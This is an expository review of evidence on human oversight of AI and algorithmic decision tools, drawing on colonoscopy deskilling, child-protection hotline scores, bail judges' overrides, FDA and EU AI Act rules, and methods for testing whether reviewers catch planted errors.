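A three-year Japanese study by Okumura and colleagues also found that detection without AI held steady, and an accompanying editorial was titled *Long-term learning and not deskilling*. Because doctors also gained experience over the three years, it is hard to isolate the effect of AI. The later studies make a large and lasting loss of skill seem less likely, but they don't rule out a smaller loss among experienced doctors who use AI every day.

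### Why lost skill would weaken oversight

A doctor can correct an AI's misses only by noticing what it didn't mark. Suppose an AI misses 10 of every 100 adenomas and the doctor notices seven of those, leaving three undetected. If the doctor's skill declines and they notice only five, the other five go undetected, even though the AI hasn't changed. The hospital would hardly notice the decline, because the combined detection rate falls only from 97% to 95%. It would notice if the AI broke down or a new camera made the AI less accurate.

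Van de Sande and colleagues accept that doctors will practise some tasks less once a machine does them reliably, and don't think this is always bad. A doctor who spends less effort on spotting polyps may inspect the folds of the bowel more thoroughly. They think it becomes dangerous when a hospital doesn't preserve the skills it needs for when the AI is absent or wrong. They recommend measuring doctors' performance separately with and without AI, and scheduling regular practice with the AI switched off.

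Some doctors think the worry about losing skills will pass. In *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026), the surgeon Nabil Chehade recalls once fearing that colleagues trained in keyhole surgery wouldn't know how to open the abdomen when something went wrong. Better technology later made opening it unnecessary in many cases. His example would apply to oversight only if AI became so reliable that it no longer needed checking, because a doctor who supervises an AI uses unaided judgement in every case, whereas opening the abdomen was a skill for emergencies.

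How a tool works may also affect which skills its users lose. At Penda, officers write down their own decision before the model comments on it, so they still practise making decisions themselves. In colonoscopy, the AI's marks appear while the doctor is still looking. A letter published beside van de Sande and colleagues' cited an eye-tracking study in which doctors' eyes moved less across the screen when they used AI, as if waiting for the marks. No study has compared the two arrangements directly.

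Practice without AI also carries a risk. The less experienced Norwegian doctors found polyps in 39.5% of patients when they had AI and in 36.3% after losing it, so doctors might be slightly more likely to miss a polyp on an AI-free day. Simulated cases would avoid that risk, provided the skill they preserve carries over to real patients.

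## Evidence from courts and child protection

Judges in one large American city have received algorithmic risk scores since the mid-2000s, and child-protection workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, have had them since 2016. Both groups often override the scores. Courts and agencies record much of what happens afterwards, so researchers can sometimes work out whether an override was right. Because the scores come without a written rationale, these studies show how people respond to a number but don't test whether they would notice a flaw in an argument.

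### Call screeners who saw the wrong score

When someone phones Allegheny County's hotline about a child, a worker decides whether to send an investigator. From August 2016, the worker also saw a score from 1 to 20, based on the predicted chance that the child would be taken from home or reported again. If the predicted risk of removal reached 18 on this scale, the software labelled the investigation mandatory, and the worker needed a supervisor's approval to skip it.

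A software fault then created an experiment that would have been unethical to run on purpose. For some families, the tool read zeros where the county's records held real entries, so it showed the wrong score. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with what the workers had seen and done.

The workers used the tool. They investigated 58% of cases that would have scored in the mandatory range before it was introduced, and 71% of cases in that range afterwards. But they investigated only 66% of the cases the screen labelled mandatory, and 57% of those it labelled mandatory by mistake. So they overrode wrong labels somewhat more often than right ones, but still investigated more than half of the wrongly flagged families. Some of those investigations may have been justified, since a worrying call can warrant one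 whatever the score.

Scores that were too low misled the workers less. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the others. Investigators then opened a case for more than half of the families they visited in the first group and 15% in the second, so the workers had apparently noticed real problems.

These workers did much better than the doctors who listened to heart sounds with a failing AI. De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that the workers heard the call themselves and could open the county's records, which were correct even when the tool misread them. The workers had also learned the job without a score. The researchers couldn't test these explanations, and workers hired later might do worse.

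Some scores also changed when they were recalculated because the county had since learned more about the family, such as who the suspected abuser was. If the caller had already told the worker this, the worker's decision would match the later score without the worker noticing the fault. The researchers think this new information affected the scores less than the fault did.

According to *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023), Cheng and colleagues (2022) found that decisions based only on the same tool would have been racially biased, and that workers reduced the bias by overriding mistaken recommendations. *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment, compared workers who had a risk tool with workers who didn't. Having the tool reduced racial disparities in investigations of children with low scores.

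These findings are compatible because Cheng compared workers using the tool with the tool alone, while the experiment compared them with people alone. Workers using a tool may be fairer than either the tool or people alone, though that conclusion combines two separate studies. A smaller gap between groups also doesn't show that workers chose the right families, since judging that would require knowing what happened to the children nobody visited.

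### The outcomes that nobody sees

Courts have the same problem. After an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant can go home before trial. If the judge detains the defendant, nobody finds out whether they would have missed a court date or committed a new crime.

Suppose a judge and an algorithm would each release 80 defendants from the same group of 100. "Misconduct" here means a missed court date or a new arrest.

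| Who would release them | Defendants | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 70 | 8 |
| Only the judge | 10 | 4 |
| Only the algorithm | 10 | Unknown |
| Neither | 10 | Unknown |

The judge's misconduct rate is 15% (12 out of 80). The algorithm's could be anywhere from 10% (8 out of 80) to 22.5% (18 out of 80), depending on how ten people who were in jail would have behaved if released. They have no recorded misconduct, and a researcher who counted this as good behaviour would conclude that the algorithm was better.

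This is the selective-outcome problem, in which the decision determines which outcomes anyone can observe. It affects training as well as testing. *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026) describes how it leaves developers without a definite label for some defendants. The old pneumonia records had a similar gap for patients with asthma.

De-Arteaga and colleagues mostly avoided the problem by comparing decisions with the recalculated score, which exists for every family, visited or not. But that score is only a prediction, so agreeing with it doesn't prove that a decision was good.

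### Judges who override the algorithm

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2025), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found that 90% of the judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and 10% did better. The 2023 working paper, which has the same main result, covers 62 judges and 37,855 cases in a mid-Atlantic city. In that version, the judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release a defendant and 54% of those to detain one.

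Angelova and colleagues could estimate the missing outcomes because the court's rota assigned cases to judges almost at random, so each judge saw a similar mix of defendants. A judge who releases nearly everyone leaves few outcomes unobserved. The researchers plotted each judge's misconduct rate against the share of defendants released and extended the trend to a judge who releases everyone. Repeating this for defendants below various risk scores gave them the algorithm's misconduct rate at different release rates. They could then compare each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, so that a judge didn't look worse merely for being lenient.

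The result depends on extending that trend correctly, although several methods of extending it gave similar answers. Without the random assignment, the estimated share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could have been anywhere from 0% to 98%, depending on what one assumed about the detained defendants.

On average, the judges' decisions led to 2.4 percentage points more misconduct than the algorithm's would have. Nearly 70% of the judges did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of people at random, though this figure is much less certain than the 90% figure. The estimated misconduct rate if everyone had been released was 14.7%, compared with 15.9% among those the judges released. If the estimate is right, the people in jail were on average less risky than those released, but the margin of error is about two percentage points either way.

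The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others and gave similar weight to the facts behind the score, such as earlier arrests. The two groups also had similar experience, politics and legal training, although the better judges were less likely to be former police officers.

The weaker and better judges differed in how they used information that the algorithm lacked. The weaker judges were less willing to release people with no telephone number or an address in another state, although neither fact predicted misconduct well. They paid less attention to warnings from court staff, which were better predictors. They also set money bail more often, while the better judges more often imposed supervision or conditions related to drugs and alcohol. In a survey, the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race, and the better ones to mental health, substance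 abuse and whether the defendant could pay.

The weaker judges also overreacted to dramatic cases. After a hearing for someone arrested for a serious violent crime while awaiting trial, these judges' release rate for other defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts. The better judges' rate hardly changed.

### Randomised trials with and without a score

In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (*PNAS*, 2025), Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues dealt with the hidden outcomes by showing the judge the advice in a randomly chosen half of the cases. In Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge either releases an arrested person on a signature or requires cash bail. The advice was a score called the Public Safety Assessment and its recommendation.

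Random assignment means that both halves should contain about the same number of people who would commit a new crime if released on a signature. Suppose each half has 1,000 people, and the judge requires cash from 250 people in each half. Of those released on a signature, 150 commit a new crime when the judge doesn't have the score, and 140 do when the judge has it. The other ten would-be offenders must be among the people who had to post cash. With the score, the judge therefore makes ten fewer mistaken releases and, because the number of cash bails is the same, ten fewer unnecessary demands for cash. The researchers can calculate this improvement of 20 decisions without knowing the total number of would-be offenders.

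Interim results from the real trial, which cover 1,891 first arrests, showed no clear improvement in the judge's decisions. According to counts in a 2024 preprint by Ben-Michael and colleagues, the judge's decision matched the recommendation in 75.5% of cases with the score and 69.9% without it, but the judge made about as many mistakes with the score as without it.

No group had its bail set by the score alone, so the researchers could only calculate a range for how well the score would have performed. Even so, relying on it alone would clearly have led to cash bail for more people who would have stayed out of trouble than the judge's decisions did. Llama 3, an open language model, also did worse than the judge when the researchers tested it in place of the score.

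This result and the finding that most judges do worse than an algorithm can both be true, because the studies measured different things. Angelova and colleagues held the release rate fixed, so they measured how well judges and the algorithm could tell risky defendants from safe ones. The Wisconsin comparison used the algorithm's recommendations as they stood, which called for cash bail in about 36% of cases, while the judge required it in about 25%. An algorithm can rank defendants accurately by risk but use the wrong threshold for recommending bail. Similarly, a hospital's classifier could rank scans accurately but flag too many of them.

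In Utah, judges were harsher than the score. Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Triage Score*, analysed a trial of the same score with 9,855 cases in four counties. The score recommended release without cash bail in about two-thirds of cases. Judges who didn't see the score released only 18% of people on those terms, and judges who saw it released 24%. Whether this is an improvement depends partly on values, because the decisions made with the score look better the more harm someone thinks cash bail does.

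Imai and colleagues estimated the missing outcomes by comparing similar cases in which judges had decided differently. Utah's judges decide from paper files, without a hearing, and the researchers had the same files. The estimates would be wrong if judges had relied on something outside the files that also predicted new crimes.

They also point out that risk scores in general don't show whether an intervention would help. Two people may each have a 30% chance of committing a crime if released, and so receive the same score, but cash bail might prevent the crime in one case and make no difference in the other. In medicine too, a patient at high risk won't necessarily benefit from the treatment.

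### What may apply to medicine

People who know more than an algorithm don't always make better decisions. The hotline workers used their extra information well, but most of the judges made worse decisions with theirs. A doctor who learns that a patient once had a severe reaction to contrast dye has an excellent reason to override an AI's advice. Another doctor may override it for a reason as weak as a missing telephone number. If a hospital recorded the reason for each override, it could check later which kinds of reason tended to lead to correct decisions.

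It would be harder to work out which doctors should have more freedom to override. Even with an average of about 600 cases per judge, Angelova and colleagues couldn't reliably measure any one judge's ability. They could show only that ability varied and that groups of judges differed.

Poor feedback may be part of the judges' problem. When the police arrest a released defendant again, the new case usually goes to a different judge. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, reports that people in laboratory studies predicted reoffending considerably less accurately when they received no immediate feedback. The pooled experiments on human-AI teams also linked feedback to better results. A single dramatic case is a poor substitute, as the judges' reactions to violent crimes show. Doctors who hear only about the worst mistakes could similarly become too cautious, so they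 need results from ordinary cases too.

People may also follow advice because doing so protects them. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied judges who received recommendations in some cases but not others. A recommendation to be lenient increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in borderline cases. Albright suggests that the recommendation reduced the consequences of a mistake for the judge. Pressure can also lead judges to follow harsher advice. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, with little change in misconduct. If doctors expect less blame for following an AI, agreeing with it more often doesn't show that they find its advice convincing.

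The 90% figure probably doesn't carry over. Bail judges in that city are allowed to consider only the risk of misconduct, so researchers can score their decisions on one outcome. Judges can have other aims when sentencing. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) describes a study by Stevenson and Doleac in Virginia, where judges gave young defendants lighter sentences despite their high risk scores. The judges also used the scores less over time, and the expected gains in public safety didn't appear. But some of those overrides may have reflected judges' views on how to punish young people rather than bad predictions. Treatment decisions also involve several aims, because patients want different things.

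Diagnosis differs from decisions in courts and child protection because the disease is already present and a later test can often confirm it. No test can show what a defendant will do next month. Hospitals can therefore uncover some outcomes that courts can't, for example by auditing the scans that the AI cleared, but they can't observe how a patient who took blood thinners would have done without them.

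## What regulators expect of the reviewing clinician

Regulators and hospitals both help decide how clinicians should check an AI's advice. In the United States, a clinician's ability to check that advice can determine whether the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversees the software.

### When the clinician's check replaces the regulator's

The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 took some decision-support software out of the legal definition of a medical device. As the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains, the software has to meet four conditions:

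1. It doesn't analyse medical images, signals from laboratory tests, or patterns such as a heart tracing.
2. It works from medical information, such as a patient's notes and test results or published guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional's decisions with recommendations, without replacing or directing that person's judgement.
4. It enables the professional to "independently review the basis" for the recommendations, so that the professional doesn't rely primarily on them.

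Software that meets all four conditions can go on sale without FDA review, so the professional's check in effect replaces the regulator's. Software that fails any of them remains a device, which hospitals can still use under FDA oversight. The classifier that reads the 52-year-old woman's scan fails the first condition, however good its explanations are.

The FDA revised its interpretation of these conditions on 6 January 2026 and corrected some leftover wording on 29 January. It didn't ask for public comment, which *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) calls unusual for changes of this size.

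Hardian Health's *The FDA's 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update*, a consultancy's comparison with the 2022 version, describes the new guidance as more relaxed about software that gives a single answer. The FDA still thinks that a specific directive fails the third condition, but it doesn't intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. A program could therefore recommend one antibiotic based on the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. But the program may be wrong that no other drug is appropriate, and a doctor who sees only one name has to think of the alternatives unprompted.

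The other main change concerns urgent decisions. The FDA used to treat urgency mainly as a reason for failing the third condition, and now treats it as a reason for failing the fourth, because a hurried professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis of a recommendation. *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), a summary by the law firm Covington, concludes that the overall approach to urgent decisions hasn't changed and that the FDA still hasn't defined "time-critical". In the FDA's examples, software that predicts a patient's future risk of heart trouble from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test can be exempt from the device rules, but the same software remains a device if it predicts trouble in the next 24 hours. A program that advises on whether a breathless woman needs a scan today would probably remain a device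 too.

The FDA's reason is that automation bias increases when people have to act fast. That is plausible, but clinicians in experiments also missed errors when they weren't rushed, so enough time doesn't guarantee a good check.

### One program that passes and one that fails

The FDA recommends that developers meet the fourth condition by stating who should use the software and for which patients, what information it needs, and how they built and tested it. The description should be in plain language, even if the software is proprietary. For each patient, the software should also show the relevant findings and flag any missing or unexpected data. Developers may use another approach if it lets the professional review the basis for the software's recommendations equally well.

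Two of the FDA's example programs show how much detail it expects. Both give a professional a list of options for a decision that is not urgent.

| | Treatment for kidney failure | Follow-up after a mammogram |
|---|---|---|
| Information used | Clearly identified | Not adequately disclosed |
| Source of the recommendations | Named guidelines, with the studies behind them | An algorithm trained on 100,000 cases from 10 sites, with no breakdown by site, breast density or ethnicity |
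| Explanation for this patient | How the record matches the guideline's criteria, and what is missing | Nothing about which findings mattered most |
| Result | Not a device | Device |

Suppose the kidney program lists peritoneal dialysis, which uses the lining of the abdomen, and shows which criteria the patient meets and that the record contains no surgical history. The doctor knows that the patient once had major bowel surgery, which can make this treatment impossible, and rules it out. The mammogram program might suggest an extra ultrasound for a woman with dense breasts, but her doctor couldn't tell whether the program used her breast density or whether the developers had tested it on enough women like her.

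The fourth condition therefore calls for both a knowledge check, which covers the guidelines and training data used for every patient, and a reasoning check, which covers how a particular patient's record matches the criteria. These checks work well for software that applies a guideline step by step. But a language model could produce the same kind of explanation without having used it to reach its answer, and the doctor would then not be reviewing the real basis for the answer. The FDA's recommendations include no test for whether the explanation reflects how the model reached its answer.

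They also do not require developers to show that professionals find errors. The condition concerns what the software is intended to make possible, so a program could meet it even if most of its users never opened the explanation. The FDA mentions only that some developers may need to test whether users can understand the information.

### Article 14 of the EU's AI Act

Under the EU's AI Act, human oversight is normally an addition to outside assessment, not a substitute for it. AI in a medical device generally counts as high-risk if the device needs an independent body's assessment before sale, and high-risk systems must also allow effective oversight. The rule, set out in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires developers to supply the system in such a way that the people overseeing it can, as appropriate:

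- understand its abilities and limits, and watch for malfunctions
- "remain aware" of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse that output
- stop the system safely.

Most of this concerns the final advice and whether to accept it. Overseers also need to know how well the system performs, but Article 14 doesn't clearly entitle them to see the rules the system relies on or its steps in a given case. The article mentions available "interpretation tools and methods" to help them interpret the output. A heat map would presumably count, although in Jabbour's study heat maps did little to protect clinicians from a biased model.

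The AI Act is unusual in naming a psychological tendency, automation bias, but awareness of the bias may not protect people from it. All the doctors in Qazi's first trial had trained in evaluating an AI's answers, and flawed suggestions still misled some of them. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, adds that the requirement would be hard to enforce, and that the Act focuses on developers and neglects design and working conditions as causes of the bias. For example, a warning in the developer's manual won't help much if a hospital allows a radiologist one minute per scan.

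When an AI system identifies someone at a distance by their face or other bodily features, Article 14 requires two competent people to verify the match separately before anyone acts on it. This rule has some exceptions for police and border control, and the article has no equivalent for a diagnosis.

None of this yet binds the makers of medical devices. All the Act's rules were originally due to take effect by August 2027, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these requirements for medical devices to 2 August 2028, partly because the technical standards were late. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, as are new copies of the same model. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. A private hospital could therefore buy an older classifier in 2029 that has never had to meet Article 14.

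The EU may also narrow the requirement before it takes effect. The European Commission wanted to remove medical devices from most of the Act, but the EU's member states and Parliament rejected this in May 2026, according to the law firm Gleiss Lutz. However, the final law gives the Commission until August 2027 to specify where it will limit particular requirements, possibly including Article 14, because other EU law already gives at least equal protection. The EU is also revising its medical device law separately, and the Council of the EU reports that Parliament aims to vote on its position in early 2027.

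### Who answers when the check fails

In the United States, state medical boards license doctors and can discipline them. In April 2024, the Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB) adopted a policy on AI, *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice*. The policy, as quoted by Ashoo, holds the physician "ultimately responsible for the use of AI" and accountable for any resulting harm. It isn't binding, but as JD Supra points out, the boards behind it regulate physicians.

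The policy assumes that physicians will check the final advice. Under the policy, physicians may be unable to explain exactly how a complex system reached its recommendation, but they are still expected to interpret the output and justify their decisions. They already use laboratory tests this way, though few could explain the chemistry.

Ashoo thinks this expectation made sense in 2024 but doubts that physicians can still meet it, given how often they miss errors in AI-generated information. The objection is that the policy assigns blame without giving physicians the means to check. For example, a doctor may send a patient home with a small clot after relying on the classifier whose training labels left out such clots. The policy holds the doctor accountable, even though only the developer or the hospital could have found that fault.

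Holding doctors responsible for the outcome gives them a reason to refuse a tool they can't check, and Parsons and Rodman expect accountability to make clinicians weigh treatments more carefully. But accountability can improve a decision only if the doctor has enough information to make a different one, and the boards' policy can't make developers disclose anything, because the boards regulate doctors, not software companies. A fairer rule would hold the doctor responsible for what a competent reader could have noticed in the patient's case, and the developer and the hospital responsible for faults that only they could find.

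### Showing that oversight works

In 2022 the policy researcher Ben Green examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms and found two flaws. First, people mostly can't do what the policies expect of them. Second, the policies create a false sense of security, because officials assume that someone will catch the errors. This makes it easier to justify using a faulty tool, and later lets the agency and the seller avoid responsibility for the harm.

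Before an agency adopted an algorithm, Green would require it to justify using one at all and to give evidence that the proposed form of human oversight works. The public could then review the case, and the agency could go ahead only with approval. The agency could choose to check knowledge, reasoning or final advice, as long as it could show that its method works.

Green wrote about governments, but the FDA's exemption raises a similar concern because it lets some software skip review on the grounds that a professional could check it. Not all the evidence on oversight is bad, though, since Allegheny County's hotline workers corrected some of the wrong scores they saw. Green's demand for proof in advance could also keep out tools that become useful only after staff have worked with them. At Penda's clinics, officers began resolving more red alerts only after the company had improved the software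 and its support for staff. A limited trial before full adoption, like Penda's, would meet much of Green's demand without ruling out such tools.

Burugupalli, Matos-Filipe and colleagues (2026), in *VITAL*, apply a similar principle to AI agents, systems that plan and carry out several steps using other software. Their framework covers drug development, not patient care, and all but one of the 13 people who wrote it work for AstraZeneca, NVIDIA or IQVIA, a company that runs clinical trials. It treats human review as a safety control that has to be tested like any other. An organisation first rates the risk as if nobody were reviewing the system:

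risk = autonomy × reversibility × transparency × effect on patients

Autonomy is scored from 1, for looking up information, to 10, for a system that changes its own behaviour. The other three factors start at 1 and rise as errors become harder to undo, harder to see or more dangerous. Multiplying the factors gives a system that helps design trials a score of 9 × 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5, or about 30, which counts as very high risk. Promising that an expert will approve each design doesn't lower this initial score. The organisation can count the expert's review only when it assesses the remaining risk, and it has to test the review as part of the system.

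The numbers are illustrative. When Burugupalli and colleagues tried milder ones, three of their four example systems fell one category. They also haven't measured whether reviewers catch more errors under the framework.

Under VITAL, review counts as effective only if the reviewer has enough information, authority and time to prevent harm. Suppose an AI agent ranks hospitals for a trial, but one component fails to pass on which hospitals have room for more patients. The ranking looks reasonable, and an expert who sees only the ranking will probably approve it. VITAL therefore calls for a reasoning check based on a record of the documents the agent opened, the tools it used and what each component passed to the next. Software can log these events as they happen, so the record doesn't depend on the model's own account, but it doesn't show how the model weighed what it found.

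One way to test a reviewer is to plant errors. *Known Good, Known Bad* (Lavinda, 2026) describes how to do this when the reviewer is an AI. A chemist prepares a laboratory report with a verified answer, then makes copies that each contain one intended error. The AI evaluates each version, is told that a teaching assistant thinks something is wrong, and finally goes through the data line by line.

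In a small trial with ChatGPT in July 2026, the AI found three of five errors at first and all five after the teaching assistant's remark. In one copy, the student had apparently used 2.75 litres of an ingredient instead of 2.75 millilitres. ChatGPT at first used the litres in its calculation and reported that the experiment had produced 51.2% of the possible yield. It later noticed the wrong unit but kept the 51.2% instead of correcting it to 55.5%. Finding an error and repairing it are therefore separate skills, and a test should score both. ChatGPT also raised doubts about the correct report, a mistake that only a test with sound cases can reveal.

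Lavinda didn't test clinicians, and each version of the report got only one conversation. But a hospital could adapt the procedure to measure the two quantities that determine whether review helps. Suppose its doctors review 50 pieces of correct advice and 50 with planted errors, all in simulated cases. They correct 30 of the errors (60%) and change 5 of the right answers to wrong ones (10%). By the break-even condition, their review would raise accuracy only if the AI is right less than about 86% of the time (0.6 ÷ 0.7). If the AI is more accurate than that, the hospital should improve the way its doctors review the advice, or have them review only some of the cases. The limit in practice may be lower, because doctors may look less carefully on the ward than in a test.
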